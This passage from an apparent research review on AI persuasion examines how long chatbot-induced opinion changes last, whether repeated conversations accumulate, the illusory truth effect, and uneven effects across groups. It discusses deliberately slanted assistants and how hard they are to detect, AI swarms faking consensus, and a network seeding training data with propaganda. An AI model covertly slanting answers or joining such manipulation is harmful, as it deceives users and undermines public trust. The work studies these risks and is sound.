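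Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on AI persuasion, raises the concern that a single assistant could become the way people reach search, shopping and political information. Its owner could then have enormous power even if each nudge were small, because people would consult it so often. The commentary also notes that similar fears have accompanied every new communication technology and often turned out to be exaggerated.

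A deliberate bias may be harder to hide than the experiments suggest. If 15% of users noticed it, as in the subtle version of the book experiment, an assistant with 100 million users would have 15 million who suspected something. Journalists and rival companies could then put the same questions to several assistants and compare the answers. Proving the bias was deliberate would still be difficult, since Salvi and colleagues warn that outsiders can hardly audit such a system without seeing its instructions and records. Slanted answers about a little-known policy could also be mistaken for an unintended lean like the one the Yale researchers found in GPT-4o.

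Competition between assistants offers some protection, since a user who distrusts one can switch to another. It protects people much less if they don't notice that an assistant is slanted, or if a government orders every company in the country to slant its assistant the same way.

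## Whether effects last and add up

Whoever controls an assistant that people use every day can repeat an argument for months. How much this repetition persuades people depends on how fast the effect of each conversation fades and whether the next one adds to what remains. Researchers have measured how fast effects fade several times but have barely measured whether they add up, so most claims about accumulation rest on assumptions.

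### How much of an effect remains

In four studies, researchers questioned people again weeks or months after a conversation with a chatbot. One was the American election experiment by Lin and colleagues. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, reports how much of the effect in that experiment remained.

| Study | Subject | Delay | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
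| *The Levers of Political Persuasion* | British policy issues | One month | 36% to 42% |
| Lin and colleagues | Harris and Trump | One month | About a third |
| Chen and colleagues | Tuition and benefits for undocumented immigrants | Five weeks | 57% |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans* | British policy issues | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

The results at about a month agree better than they seem to. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the effect fell from 0.363 to 0.206 points on a five-point scale. If the errors in those two estimates are independent, the true share of the effect that remained could plausibly be from 38% to 76%. Only 3,412 of the 5,198 participants came back, which adds some uncertainty. About 40% of the effect remaining after a month is therefore a reasonable working estimate.

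Changes of opinion don't seem to last any longer after a conversation than after a video. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the effect of the teacher's video faded at almost exactly the same rate as the chatbot's.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* has the longest follow-up. In September 2026 the researchers heard back from 2,782 people, half of whom had held their conversation at least ten months earlier. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 scale points to 1.9, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

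The researchers had reason to expect the AI's effect to fade faster. The AI sends long messages almost instantly, which gives people little time to think of objections, and opinions adopted without much thought tend not to last. They found no sign of this, but the human estimate is too imprecise to show that the AI's effect fades more slowly. They had not registered a plan for this follow-up in advance. They also gave participants in the fundraising experiment a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months, and found no remaining effect of either the AI or the canvassers on donations.

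An earlier test suggested much faster fading. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a safety report on the model, describes a survey of more than 3,800 people about which party they would prefer in a hypothetical vote. Spoken conversations with the AI had 65% of the effect of conversations with a person. A week later, the AI's effect was 0.8%. The two percentages measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the effect lasted, but 0.8% is close to zero. Party preference may return to normal faster than an opinion about a policy.

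The ten-month result also shows that effects don't fade at a constant rate. If an effect lost 60% of its size every month, only about 0.01% of it would remain after ten months. The measured figure was 14%, so the fading probably slows down after the first weeks. Baum and colleagues cite a similar pattern in a 2018 study of newspaper opinion pieces, whose effects halved within ten days and then held steady for up to a month.

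### A study that reported growth

One recent experiment seems to contradict all of this, because its effect grew. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people at the University of Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight events were on a scale from 1 to 9. In one, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. After each rating, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes. For four events, the chatbot tried to change the rating. For the other four, it chatted about something harmless, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets.

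The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation and was 6.81 two weeks later, among the 47 people who answered again. When it argued for strictness, as it did with only 26 of them, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67.

Teng and colleagues describe this as an effect that strengthened over two weeks. The effect size did grow when measured in standard deviations, but with so few people that is weak evidence of real growth, and chance could easily explain the difference between the immediate and later ratings in both directions.

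It is also unclear how much of the effect lasted. Someone who rates the teacher's behaviour at 8 today might have said 7 on another day. If researchers pick out people who gave high ratings and ask them again later, their average rating will tend to fall even if nobody has changed their mind. Low ratings will tend to rise for the same reason. This effect, called regression to the mean, looks like persuasion here because the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale.

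The paper's supplement contains evidence of this. Two weeks later, people also gave lower ratings to events they had rated above 5 and never discussed with the persuasive chatbot, and the drop was statistically significant. The drift doesn't show up in the main comparison because that comparison averages the high and low control ratings, which move in opposite directions.

The immediate effect is better supported, since similar ratings in the control group did not change during the five-minute chat. But the control conversations were about topics such as pets, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the chatbot's arguments from the effect of thinking about the event for five minutes. Choosing the chatbot's side at random would have solved the first problem, and a neutral discussion of the same event would have solved the second. For now, the follow-ups with thousands of people deserve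 much more weight.

### A model of repeated conversations

A simple model shows how far repeated conversations could take someone. Let e be the effect of one conversation and r the share of it that survives until the next. After one conversation the total effect is e. After two it is e + re, and after three it is e + re + r²e. Each old contribution keeps shrinking, so the total approaches a ceiling:

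ceiling = e / (1 − r)

If 40% of an effect survives a month and conversations are monthly, the ceiling is e / 0.6, or about 1.7e. A year of monthly conversations would therefore move someone less than twice as far as one conversation does.

More frequent conversations leave less time for each effect to fade before the next. At the same rate of fading, 81% of an effect survives a week and 97% survives a day, so the ceiling on the total effect is about 5e for weekly conversations and 33e for daily ones. However often the conversations happen, the total reaches about 60% of its ceiling in the first month and 94% within three months.

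The model assumes that effects fade at a constant rate, that the hundredth conversation works as well as the first, and that nobody argues for the other side. These assumptions can't all hold for long, persuasive conversations repeated every day. The average conversation in the large British study moved people by 9.4 points, and the model's total for daily conversations is 33 times that, or 310 points on a scale that ends at 100. Tiny effects give totals that are at least possible. If a passing remark moved someone by 0.1 points and was repeated every day, its effect would level off at 3.3 points.

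The table compares the basic model with two alternatives. In the first, 14% of each effect never fades, and the rest fades fast enough that 40% of the whole effect is left after a month. In the second, effects fade as in the basic model, but later conversations do less because a person can move at most 3e, and each conversation covers a third of the distance left to that limit. The 14% comes from the ten-month follow-up, but the limit of 3e is invented.

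| Conversations | Basic model | Fading levels off (total after one year) | Later conversations do less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 1.7e | 2.9e | 1.4e |
| Weekly | 5e | 11e | 2.2e |
| Daily | 33e | 73e | 2.8e |

The choice of assumptions makes only a modest difference to the total for monthly conversations, but for daily ones the total could be anywhere from under 3e to over 70e. If part of every effect is permanent, the total keeps growing for as long as the conversations continue. If people soon reach a limit on how far their views can shift, a year of daily persuasion achieves little more than a few effective conversations. The total depends mostly on whether later conversations still work, so knowing how fast effects fade isn't enough to estimate it.

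The fading measured in the follow-up studies already includes the effect of a normal amount of opposition, because participants went back to their ordinary lives, where some of them heard arguments from the other side. Subtracting the same opposition again would count it twice. If rival campaigns or companies also began using chatbots, effects could fade faster than they did in these studies.

### When repetition is worth the trouble

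The date of the last conversation matters a great deal. Suppose a campaign talks to a voter every month and stops a month before polling day. In the basic model, the total effect is 1.7e just after the last conversation, and 40% of that, about 0.7e, remains on polling day. A single conversation on the eve of the election would have a larger effect, about e. In the formula for total change, the adjustment for repetition (a) is 1.7 and persistence (p) is 0.4, so fading more than cancels the gain from repetition.

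In the basic model, a conversation adds the same effect, e, whether the listener is new or has heard the argument ten times. Twelve conversations with one person therefore produce the same total effect as one conversation with each of twelve people on the same dates. If later conversations with the same person have less effect, the campaign gains more by finding new listeners. Repetition makes sense mainly when new listeners are scarce or expensive to reach, or when the campaign needs a large change in one person, such as getting them to abandon a party they have always supported.

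The model also helps to interpret Kalla's stealth experiment. If effects fade at a constant rate, eight weeks is long enough for the total effect to reach about 82% of its ceiling, so a longer experiment would have found only a slightly larger effect. If part of each effect is permanent, however, the total might keep growing well beyond its eight-week level.

### An attempt to measure accumulation

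Baum and colleagues tried to measure whether the effects of partisan news fade and whether they add up. They surveyed the same Americans three times in 2017, a week apart, starting with 7,393 people and ending with 4,526. In each of the first two weeks, participants read one short article: a Fox News piece against legalising marijuana, an MSNBC piece in favour, or a piece about grocery shopping. The researchers assigned the article to some people and let others choose. In the third week, participants only answered questions.

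The Fox article moved opinion by 0.139 standard deviations at first, and its effect was 0.217 two weeks later. This is weak evidence that the effect grew, because the margins of error overlap heavily and the people in this comparison had chosen another article to read in between. The MSNBC article had no clear effect at any point.

Two further experiments measured views on breaking up large technology companies. An MSNBC video raised the number of companies people wanted to break up by 0.485 on average. A week later, about half of that effect remained, while the effect of two Fox articles had almost disappeared. Baum and colleagues conclude that even a short article or clip can have an effect that lasts a week, but their results vary too much by outlet and question to give a single rate of fading.

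The test for accumulation compared people who read an article from the same outlet in both weeks with people who read one from that outlet only in the second week. It could use only the 1,194 people who had no choice of article in either week, and they were split among nine combinations of articles, with at most 148 people in each. The resulting estimate was too imprecise to be of much use. Two Fox articles could have had anywhere from −4.6 to 5.9 times the effect of one, a range that covers strong accumulation, no accumulation and a severe backlash.

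The team then calculated how many people a test would need to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming that two Fox articles have exactly twice the effect of one.

| Combinations of articles in the experiment | People needed |
|---|---|
| 9 | 33,083 |
| 5 | 18,379 |
| 3 | 11,028 |

Baum and colleagues consider even these numbers optimistic. They expect a second article to have a smaller effect than the first, and smaller effects take more participants to detect. They conclude that experiments can't realistically answer the question for partisan media unless researchers make strong assumptions about how effects accumulate.

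### What each side can claim

The claim that small influences accumulate therefore goes beyond the evidence. Teng and colleagues write that even subtle effects could build up to large changes as billions of people rely on chatbots, but nobody in their experiment discussed the same event with the persuasive chatbot twice. Karell's suggestion that the effects of slanted historical summaries could compound has the same weakness. Anyone making such a claim needs at least to state a value for r and give a reason to think that later conversations would still persuade people.

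Baum and colleagues' failure to find accumulation isn't good evidence against it either, because their experiment would probably have missed it even if it existed. They describe two earlier experiments that do give some evidence against accumulation. In one, a second partisan editorial added less than the first, and in the other, repetition added nothing. Studies of real television audiences suggest that effects do accumulate, since they link regular viewing of partisan channels to changes in how people vote. But viewers choose their channels, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the programmes from the opinions that led people to watch them.

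In *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) had 770 Italians discuss climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation with a chatbot once a week for four weeks. Each person kept the same topic and model throughout, and after every session rated how much the conversation had changed their opinion.

This design can't show whether the conversations' effects add up, because it had no comparison group that skipped them. Opinions might have drifted over the four weeks anyway, and people often misjudge what changed their minds. The 770 were also unusually persistent, since 2,644 people had registered. The dataset is more useful for studying how the conversations themselves change from week to week.

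*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a position paper led by researchers at Google, argues that work on manipulation has concentrated on what a model does within a single session. Persuasion spread over many sessions is subtler and harder to detect. The paper also points out that longer trials lose participants, and that people who know researchers are recording them may not use a chatbot as they normally would.

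### Why a test with chatbots would be easier

Baum and colleagues' pessimism applies to weak doses. The number of people a test needs falls with the square of the effect, so detecting an effect twice as large takes a quarter as many. The open conversation in Kalla's experiment moved people by 0.36 standard deviations, about 2.6 times as much as the Fox article.

Suppose researchers compare people who have two such conversations with people who have only the second. If the conversations are a week apart and 81% of the first effect survives, the two groups should differ by about 0.29 standard deviations. The study would then need roughly 2,500 people, based on scaling down Baum and colleagues' smallest design. If the conversations are a month apart, only 40% of the first effect survives, and the study would need about 10,000 people. Both sample sizes are feasible, since the large British study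 recruited several times as many people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* lists repeated conversations as a question for future research.

A good test would compare people who have both conversations, only the first, only the second, and neither. Without the first-only and no-conversation groups, a small gain from the second conversation could mean either that the first effect had faded or that the second conversation did less than it would have done alone. With all four groups, researchers could measure how much of the first conversation's effect remains and check whether the second adds as much to it as it would produce alone.

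The small nudges in everyday use that many people worry about would still be very hard to test. If one dose moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, which is the effect of Kalla's entire eight weeks of stealth persuasion, a test would need about 184,000 people by the same scaling, even if nothing faded between doses. Few academic teams could recruit that many, but a company with millions of chatbot users could.

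## Repeated claims and the illusory truth effect

Nobody has shown whether the persuasive effects of repeated conversations accumulate, but there is much better evidence about the simpler case of repeated statements. People tend to judge a statement truer if they have seen or heard it before, even when nobody gives them a reason to believe it. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. If it also occurs with chatbots and automated accounts, a persuader could make a claim more believable just by having them repeat it often.

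### The standard experiment

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino first reported the effect in 1977. They had college students rate the truth of plausible statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. Some were true, such as "Lithium is the lightest of all metals", and some were false, such as "The capybara is the largest of the marsupials". Later sessions mixed repeated statements with new ones. Hassan and Barber (2021) recount in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* that the students rated the repeated statements truer each time, whether or not they were true.

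In most later experiments, people first read a list of obscure statements, often while doing an unrelated task such as rating how interesting each one is. Minutes or weeks later, they rate the truth of each statement in a second list, which mixes the old statements with new ones. The effect is the difference between the average truth ratings of the repeated and new statements.

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 such studies with 31,184 participants in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. They estimate an effect of 0.37 standard deviations after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. The correction matters because an earlier review found that 96% of studies of the effect had reported a significant result, which suggests that some studies without one were never published. Many papers also left out statistics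 needed for the meta-analysis, and different ways of filling in the missing statistics gave estimates from 0.35 to 0.44.

The 0.37 isn't comparable to the 0.36 standard deviations from the open conversation in Kalla's experiment, because it measures how true people think a piece of trivia is, while Kalla measured political attitudes.

### Why repetition makes a claim seem true

The usual explanation is that a statement is easier to process the second time, and people treat this ease, called fluency, as a sign of truth. This is often sensible, since people usually hear the true version of a claim more often than any particular false one. In support of this explanation, people also rate statements as truer when they appear in an easy-to-read font, and researchers have reversed the effect by teaching people to associate ease with falsehood.

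Another account, the referential theory, attributes the effect to links in memory. Reading that the zipper was invented in Norway strengthens the link between "zipper" and "Norway", and people judge a statement truer when its parts fit together. The two accounts are compatible, because stronger links may make a repeated statement easier to process.

A third possibility is that people forget where they read a statement and assume it came from a more reliable source. If so, the effect should grow as they forget the source. In *The Trajectory of Truth*, Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) tested the same 567 people at four delays. On a seven-point scale, repeated statements scored 0.68 points higher than new ones immediately, 0.39 higher after a day, 0.27 after a week and 0.14 after a month. This decline makes forgetting the source an unlikely main cause, although the experiment wasn't designed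 to separate the explanations.

About a fifth of the immediate effect remained after a month, roughly half the share that remains after a persuasive conversation with a chatbot. Ye and colleagues found that delay had no consistent influence, but they were mostly comparing different studies with different materials, so Henderson and colleagues' experiment is better evidence on delay.

### What each further repetition adds

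Few studies had repeated a statement more than three times before Hassan and Barber's experiments. In their second experiment, 57 people read trivia statements up to 27 times in a session of about an hour. A week later they rated the statements from 1 (not truthful) to 6 (very truthful).

| Times shown the week before | Average rating | Rise since the row above | Rise per extra showing |
|---|---|---|---|
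| 0 | 3.64 | | |
| 1 | 4.26 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 9 | 4.78 | 0.52 | 0.065 |
| 18 | 4.72 | −0.06 | −0.007 |
| 27 | 4.87 | 0.15 | 0.017 |

The first showing raised the average rating by 0.62 points, and the next 26 together raised it by 0.61. The differences between 9, 18 and 27 showings were small enough to be due to chance. Hassan and Barber describe the curve as logarithmic, which means each doubling of the number of showings adds about the same amount.

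In *The effects of repetition on belief in naturalistic settings*, Fazio, Pillai and Patel found a similar curve in a more realistic setting. They sent 435 Americans five text messages a day for 15 days, each with a trivia statement, and then asked them to rate ten of the statements. Counting the final survey, people had seen each of the ten between 1 and 16 times. Each doubling of the number of exposures raised the rating by about 0.25 points on a six-point scale. (The paper describes this as the rise per unit of the natural logarithm, but the way the team coded the data makes it the rise per doubling.) Spreading the repeats out instead of sending them on consecutive days made no detectable difference.

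Even without repetition, people could partly tell true statements from false ones. True statements averaged 4.81 across the experiment and false ones 3.87. Going from 1 view to 16 is four doublings, which together add about 1 point. On these figures, a true statement that people saw only in the survey would score about 4.3, and a false one they had already received in 15 texts about 4.4. Repetition was enough to make up for being false, at least for obscure facts such as the name of Pinocchio's goldfish.

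These results also give rough values for a, the adjustment for repetition in the formula for total change. In Hassan and Barber's experiment, 27 showings had about twice the effect of one. In the texting experiment, 15 earlier messages had about four times the effect of one. So for trivia, the effect grows with repetition, but far more slowly than the number of exposures. A persuader who showed a claim once to each of 27 people would raise their ratings by a combined 16.7 points, compared with 1.2 points for showing it 27 times to one person.

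### When the effect shrinks or reverses

The average of 0.37 covers very different conditions. The table gives some of Ye and colleagues' estimates for groups of studies.

| Condition | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary statements, such as trivia | 0.41 |
| News headlines | 0.17 |
| General warning beforehand that some statements may be false | 0.34 |
| No such warning | 0.44 |
| People judged each statement's truth when they first read it | 0.10 |
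| A cue that the particular statement was false | −0.18 |

Ye and colleagues found no significant benefit from a general warning once they accounted for other differences between the studies. Asking people to judge each statement when they first encounter it works much better, probably because it makes them use what they already know, though the protection seems to wear off after about two days. Cues about a particular statement can even reverse the effect, so that people rate the repeated statement as less true than a new one. The strongest cues were telling people afterwards that the statement was false and attributing it to an unreliable source. Simply labelling it "false" had no reliable effect, but this finding is based on only five results.

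If the same holds for chatbots, a standing notice that an assistant can make mistakes would protect users much less than a correction of the specific claim.

Repetition can make a false claim seem truer even to people who know the right answer. Pacific Standard's *The Persuasive Power of Repeated Falsehoods* describes an experiment in which people read that a sari is the short plaid skirt worn by Scots. They later rated this truer than they otherwise would have, even if they could correctly name the skirt. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports a similar result for people whose general views should have made them suspicious of the claims.

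The evidence on absurd claims is less consistent. Hassan and Barber cite research that found the effect even for statements like "The earth is a perfect square", while Ye and colleagues say that repetition does not reliably make extremely implausible statements seem truer.

It is also unclear how the illusory truth effect changes when people are only half paying attention, as they often are on social media. Hassan and Barber suspect that boredom made the effects they measured larger, because people who read carelessly don't check what they read. But *An ongoing secondary task can reduce the illusory truth effect* found that doing another task at the same time can weaken the effect.

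### From facts to opinions and votes

Political persuasion usually tries to change opinions, and whether repetition makes an opinion seem truer may depend on how people first read it. Riesthuis and Woods (2023), in *That's just like, your opinion, man*, showed people statements such as "The death penalty is one of the best deterrents for violent crime". When people first sorted the statements by topic, they later rated repeated opinions 0.12 points truer on a seven-point scale, the same rise as for true factual statements. When they first classified each statement as fact or opinion, ratings of repeated political opinions rose by 0.04 points, indistinguishable from zero, while ratings of facts still rose by 0.16.

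Even the 0.12 is uncertain, because everyone saw the same statements repeated and the same ones as new, so the repeated statements may have been slightly more believable to begin with. In addition, Riesthuis and Woods asked people how true the opinions were, not whether they agreed with them. Someone could come to believe that a tax raises £2 billion a year and still oppose the tax.

Evidence from real politics is suggestive, but it can't isolate the effect of repetition because people often hear repeated rebuttals along with a repeated claim. *All the President's Lies* compared how often Donald Trump repeated false claims with how many people believed them. Republicans were more likely to believe the claims he repeated most, while Democrats were less likely to. The difference may come from the news each group follows, since some outlets amplify a claim and others debunk it.

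In the dissertation *The persuasiveness of political targeting*, Chu (2025) tracked the Facebook advertisements that Dutch voters saw before the 2021 general election. People who saw more advertisements for a party were slightly more likely to vote for it, especially if they knew little about politics. But the advertisements were not assigned at random, so they may have reached people who already leaned toward the party. Even if the advertisements did affect votes, the cause could be their arguments, images or party names rather than the illusory truth effect.

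### When repetition annoys people

People who notice that someone is trying to persuade them may resist, a response psychologists call reactance. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback in which people read a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme. The interview included the sentence "microcredits reduced poverty in emerging nations" one, three, five or seven times. Repetition directly increased readers' belief in the claim, but it also made them suspect a persuasion attempt and trust the speaker less, which reduced their belief.

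Advertisers face a related problem called wear-out. In one meta-analysis cited by Hassan and Barber, attitudes improved over about the first ten exposures to an advertisement and then declined.

In *How repeated exposure to persuasive messaging shapes message responses over time*, Skurka and Keating (2024) varied how many advertisements about distracted driving people saw each day for nearly two weeks. The advertisements produced more reactance than other messages, and people grew angrier with each exposure. They did not become more tired of the messages, and their attitudes did not change.

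But annoyance doesn't always keep growing. In an experiment by Chu, people rated political advertisements as less interesting, informative and persuasive over the first days, but the ratings later recovered. Chu suggests that longer gaps between exposures may prevent wear-out. If so, a claim that comes up in a chat every week or two might avoid the irritation that a daily advertisement causes.

### One assistant, or several that agree

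A chatbot rarely repeats itself word for word, but this may not weaken the illusory truth effect. In the studies that Ye and colleagues reviewed, reworded statements had at least as large an effect as exact repeats, although only 16 of the 366 results involved rewording. An assistant might therefore make a claim more believable by mentioning it in different words in answers about tax, shopping and history.

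The rest of the argument is extrapolated from experiments in which researchers wrote the statements and decided when people saw them. An assistant has to wait until a subject comes up, and that may have happened rarely in Kalla's eight weeks of stealth persuasion. The dose curve suggests that rarity would matter less for belief in a fact than for a change of attitude, because the first mention accounts for so much of the increase in belief. Kalla measured attitudes to a policy, so users could have come to believe some of the chatbot's factual claims without the main result showing it.

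Users' trust in an assistant could strengthen or weaken the effect of repetition. People who regard an assistant as a reliable source may accept a claim with little or no repetition. But in studies that gave people a cue that a statement was true, repetition had a larger effect, 0.70 standard deviations compared with 0.43 without a cue, though this difference depended on how Ye and colleagues filled in missing data. A user who asks an assistant for evidence is judging the claim's truth at first contact, which is the condition that nearly removes the effect.

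Comparing assistants is one protection against a slanted assistant, but their agreement is good evidence only if they reached their answers independently. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each of five sources judges such claims correctly 60% of the time. If all five independently call it true, the odds that it is true are 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, a probability of 88%. If the other four copied the first, the probability is still 60%. Assistants that learned from the same web pages, or searched the same ones, fall somewhere between these cases.

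Propagandists may already be trying to exploit this. In the *Science* policy article *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. They infer that the articles are meant mainly for the software that collects text for training language models. If the tactic works, several competing assistants could repeat the same false claim without any of their developers intending it.

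### Apparent agreement among many accounts

Schroeder and colleagues focus mainly on swarms, groups of AI-controlled accounts that have persistent identities, coordinate towards a shared goal and adapt to people's reactions with little human supervision. A swarm could post the same message in many online communities, in a different voice each time, and have its accounts like one another's posts. This would look like wide agreement to readers.

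This could persuade people in two ways. Repetition can work on anyone who sees the claim again. People also take agreement among strangers as evidence, as in the example of the five sources, and many want to share their peers' views. A single account that posts a claim ten times benefits only from repetition and may look like spam, while ten accounts that post it once each could benefit from both repetition and apparent agreement, and would be less likely to provoke the suspicion that Koch and Zerback found.

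Ordinary propaganda accounts already try to do this. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes swarms from sets of fake personas that mainly follow human operators, and from human-led campaigns that use AI to write posts. By that definition, many of the operations OpenAI has exposed were not swarms, so their weak reach does not establish how well a swarm would do.

Schroeder and colleagues call their warnings conditional, and they do not measure how far a swarm changes anyone's beliefs. The one result they cite on real opinion comes from Russia's 2016 Twitter operation, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The dose curve offers a partial explanation, because dozens of extra posts to the same few people would have added little. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI removes limits of cost and speed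 that held such operations back. A swarm that spread its posts more evenly would also get more effect from each one, if it could find the audience.

*The illusory truth effect*, a review by Udry and Barber (2024), reports that people are more willing to share headlines they have seen before. A swarm that repeats a claim might therefore get real people to share it, and their friends have more reason to trust them than the swarm.

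The researchers who ran the climate experiment make a similar leap in an article for USC Dornsife, a college of the University of Southern California. They warn that as AI-driven bots fill social media, the sheer repetition of lies may erode public support for climate action. Their experiment measured belief in climate-sceptical claims, so they are extrapolating when they extend the result to bots, to the scale of social media and to a loss of support for policy.

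A swarm could also do harm without persuading anyone. Schroeder and colleagues point out that some operators may welcome being exposed, because people who learn that much of what they read is fake may stop trusting real posts too. They propose that platforms let users hide posts that probably come from a swarm. The research on repetition supports hiding these posts rather than labelling them, because a claim can't become familiar to a reader who never sees it.

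An experiment could separate the two kinds of influence by showing everyone the same claim the same number of times, from one account for some people and from many for others. Simulations are a cheaper alternative, and Schroeder and colleagues suggest using AI agents in artificial social networks to find how persuasive a swarm can be. But Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, found that AI agents are unreliable stand-ins for people. They had four language models play social media users, showed them the same statement in five news feeds and then asked for ratings. One model rated the repeated statement truer, as people do. Another rated it higher on everything, including how interesting and important it was. A third rated it slightly truer but lower on other qualities, and the fourth, GPT-5-nano, showed no effect on truth ratings. The same simulated swarm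 could therefore look dangerous or harmless depending on which model stood in for people.

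## Averages and strongly affected minorities

Nearly all the effects described so far are averages. An average shift of 1 point on a 100-point scale could mean that everyone moved by 1 point, or that one person in a hundred moved from 0 to 100 and the rest didn't move. Researchers call effects heterogeneous when they differ between people.

### Two ways to move the average by 1 point

Suppose 100 million people rate a proposal from 0 to 100, and their ratings form a rough bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. If everyone moves up by 1 point, about 2 million people cross the midpoint, because about 2% of them started less than a point below it. If 1 million people jump from 0 to 100 instead, the average also rises by 1 point, but only those 1 million change sides.

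The even shift would therefore do more to change the result of a close referendum. The uneven one is worse when a belief can hurt the person who holds it. If the statement were "I should stop taking my medication", few people would act on a 1-point shift, but many of the million who had become certain might stop taking it.

A net change in percentage points can hide movement in both directions. If support rises from 50% to 51%, a chatbot may have persuaded 1% of people and driven away nobody, or persuaded 11% and driven away 10%. An experiment can't distinguish these cases directly, because no participant both has the conversation and goes without it.

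### How researchers look for uneven effects

The most trustworthy method is to name the groups before collecting any data and then estimate the effect in each. In their election experiments, for example, Lin and colleagues planned in advance to analyse how likely people were to vote separately for each candidate's supporters. The method works only if the researchers guess correctly which groups will differ.

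Comparing the spread of people's answers requires no such guess. If a conversation moves everyone equally, their answers shift but the spread stays the same, so a change in the spread is a sign of uneven effects. But this test can miss even an extreme case. If one person in a hundred jumps from 0 to 100, the standard deviation of the final ratings hardly changes (from 20 to 19.97), because those people are as far from the middle after the jump as before.

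The spread of individual changes reveals more than the average does. Suppose people's ratings naturally vary between two surveys, and the changes have a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard deviation stays at 10 if everyone moves by 1 extra point, but rises to about 14 if one person in a hundred jumps by 100. Careless answers also produce large jumps, but these should be about equally common in the comparison group.

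A third method uses machine learning to search for the groups. A causal forest repeatedly divides people by characteristics such as age or party to find the divisions where the effect differs most. It combines many such searches, and researchers then check the results on people whose data it didn't use. Lin and colleagues gave a causal forest 19 characteristics of their Canadian participants and 18 of their Polish ones. The most important characteristic in Canada was trust in AI, and people who trusted it more were easier to persuade. In Poland it was age, and older people were harder to persuade.

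Lin and colleagues label these searches exploratory. The Canadian search used only the 766 people who had talked to the standard version of the chatbot, and some of them had to be set aside for the check. The winners could differ because the countries really differ, or by chance.

### Why differences between groups are hard to establish

Detecting a difference in effect between two groups takes far more people than detecting an average effect. Suppose a conversation moves people by 4 scale points on average, and their ratings have a standard deviation of 20. An experiment with about 800 people has an 80% chance of detecting that effect. Now suppose the effect is 5 points for men and 3 for women. An experiment with equal numbers of men and women would need about 12,500 people to have the same chance of detecting this difference.

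The difference between the two groups' effects is harder to detect than the average effect for two reasons. Each group's effect is estimated from only half the sample, and subtracting one estimate from the other combines their errors, so the standard error of the difference is twice that of the average effect. The difference is also half as large as the average effect, which makes it a quarter as large relative to its standard error. Making up that factor of four takes 16 times as many people, because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size.

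The American election experiment shows how fragile such a finding can be. The 2.9-point gap between the pro-Harris and pro-Trump groups (standard error 0.44) varied by about 1.9 points (standard error 0.88) between conversations about the candidates' policies and those about their personalities. When Lin and colleagues excluded 65 people who had failed an attention check, the overall gap hardly changed, but the difference between the two kinds of conversation fell to 1.6 points and was no longer statistically significant.

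Researchers also tend to test many groups. A team that tests 19 unrelated characteristics has a 62% chance of finding at least one statistically significant difference even if no real ones exist. If the team reports only that result, it will look like a discovery, but a second experiment will probably not replicate it. Real differences can also look smaller the second time, as the benefit of personalisation did in larger studies.

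Plausible ideas about who is persuadable can also be wrong. *Shared demographic characteristics do not reliably facilitate persuasion in interpersonal conversations* combined eight experiments on doorstep canvassing and video calls, and consistently found that persuaders did no better with people of their own gender.

### Which people moved further

The clearest difference in AI experiments is between people who already agree with the chatbot and people who don't. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, initial opponents moved about 60% further than the average participant. This may be partly because they had more room to move, since someone who starts at 95 out of 100 can gain at most 5 points. But opinions also changed mostly among non-supporters in the petition experiments, and there Hackenburg and colleagues checked for this limit and concluded that it didn't explain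 the pattern.

People with strong views can still be persuaded. In their experiment on the Massachusetts psychedelics measure, Lin and colleagues also had chatbots argue against people with extreme views. Strong opponents moved 14.8 scale points towards legalisation, while strong supporters moved 5.6 points away from it. With only 99 opponents and 209 supporters, the difference between these effects is borderline statistically significant.

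People who already support a candidate can still become more likely to vote. Trump supporters said they were 2.2 points more likely to vote, on a scale from 0 to 100, after talking to the pro-Trump chatbot than after talking to the pro-Harris one. This average combined 4.0 points among those who had been less than certain to vote with 0.8 among those who had already put themselves at 100. The corresponding effects of the pro-Harris chatbot on Harris supporters were 5.2 and 0.5 points. Lin and colleagues chose this split after seeing the data, but the pattern makes sense because someone already certain to vote can't become more so.

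There is less evidence that party itself matters. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), an early version of the debate experiment with GPT-4, tested gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and party, and found a significant effect only for party. Republicans had 60% higher odds than Democrats of moving towards their opponent's view, whether the opponent was human or AI. The plausible range for that figure is 6% to 141%, and testing six characteristics gives about an 11% chance of at least one result this strong by luck. In the American election experiment, the chatbots changed Harris and Trump supporters' stated votes by similar amounts.

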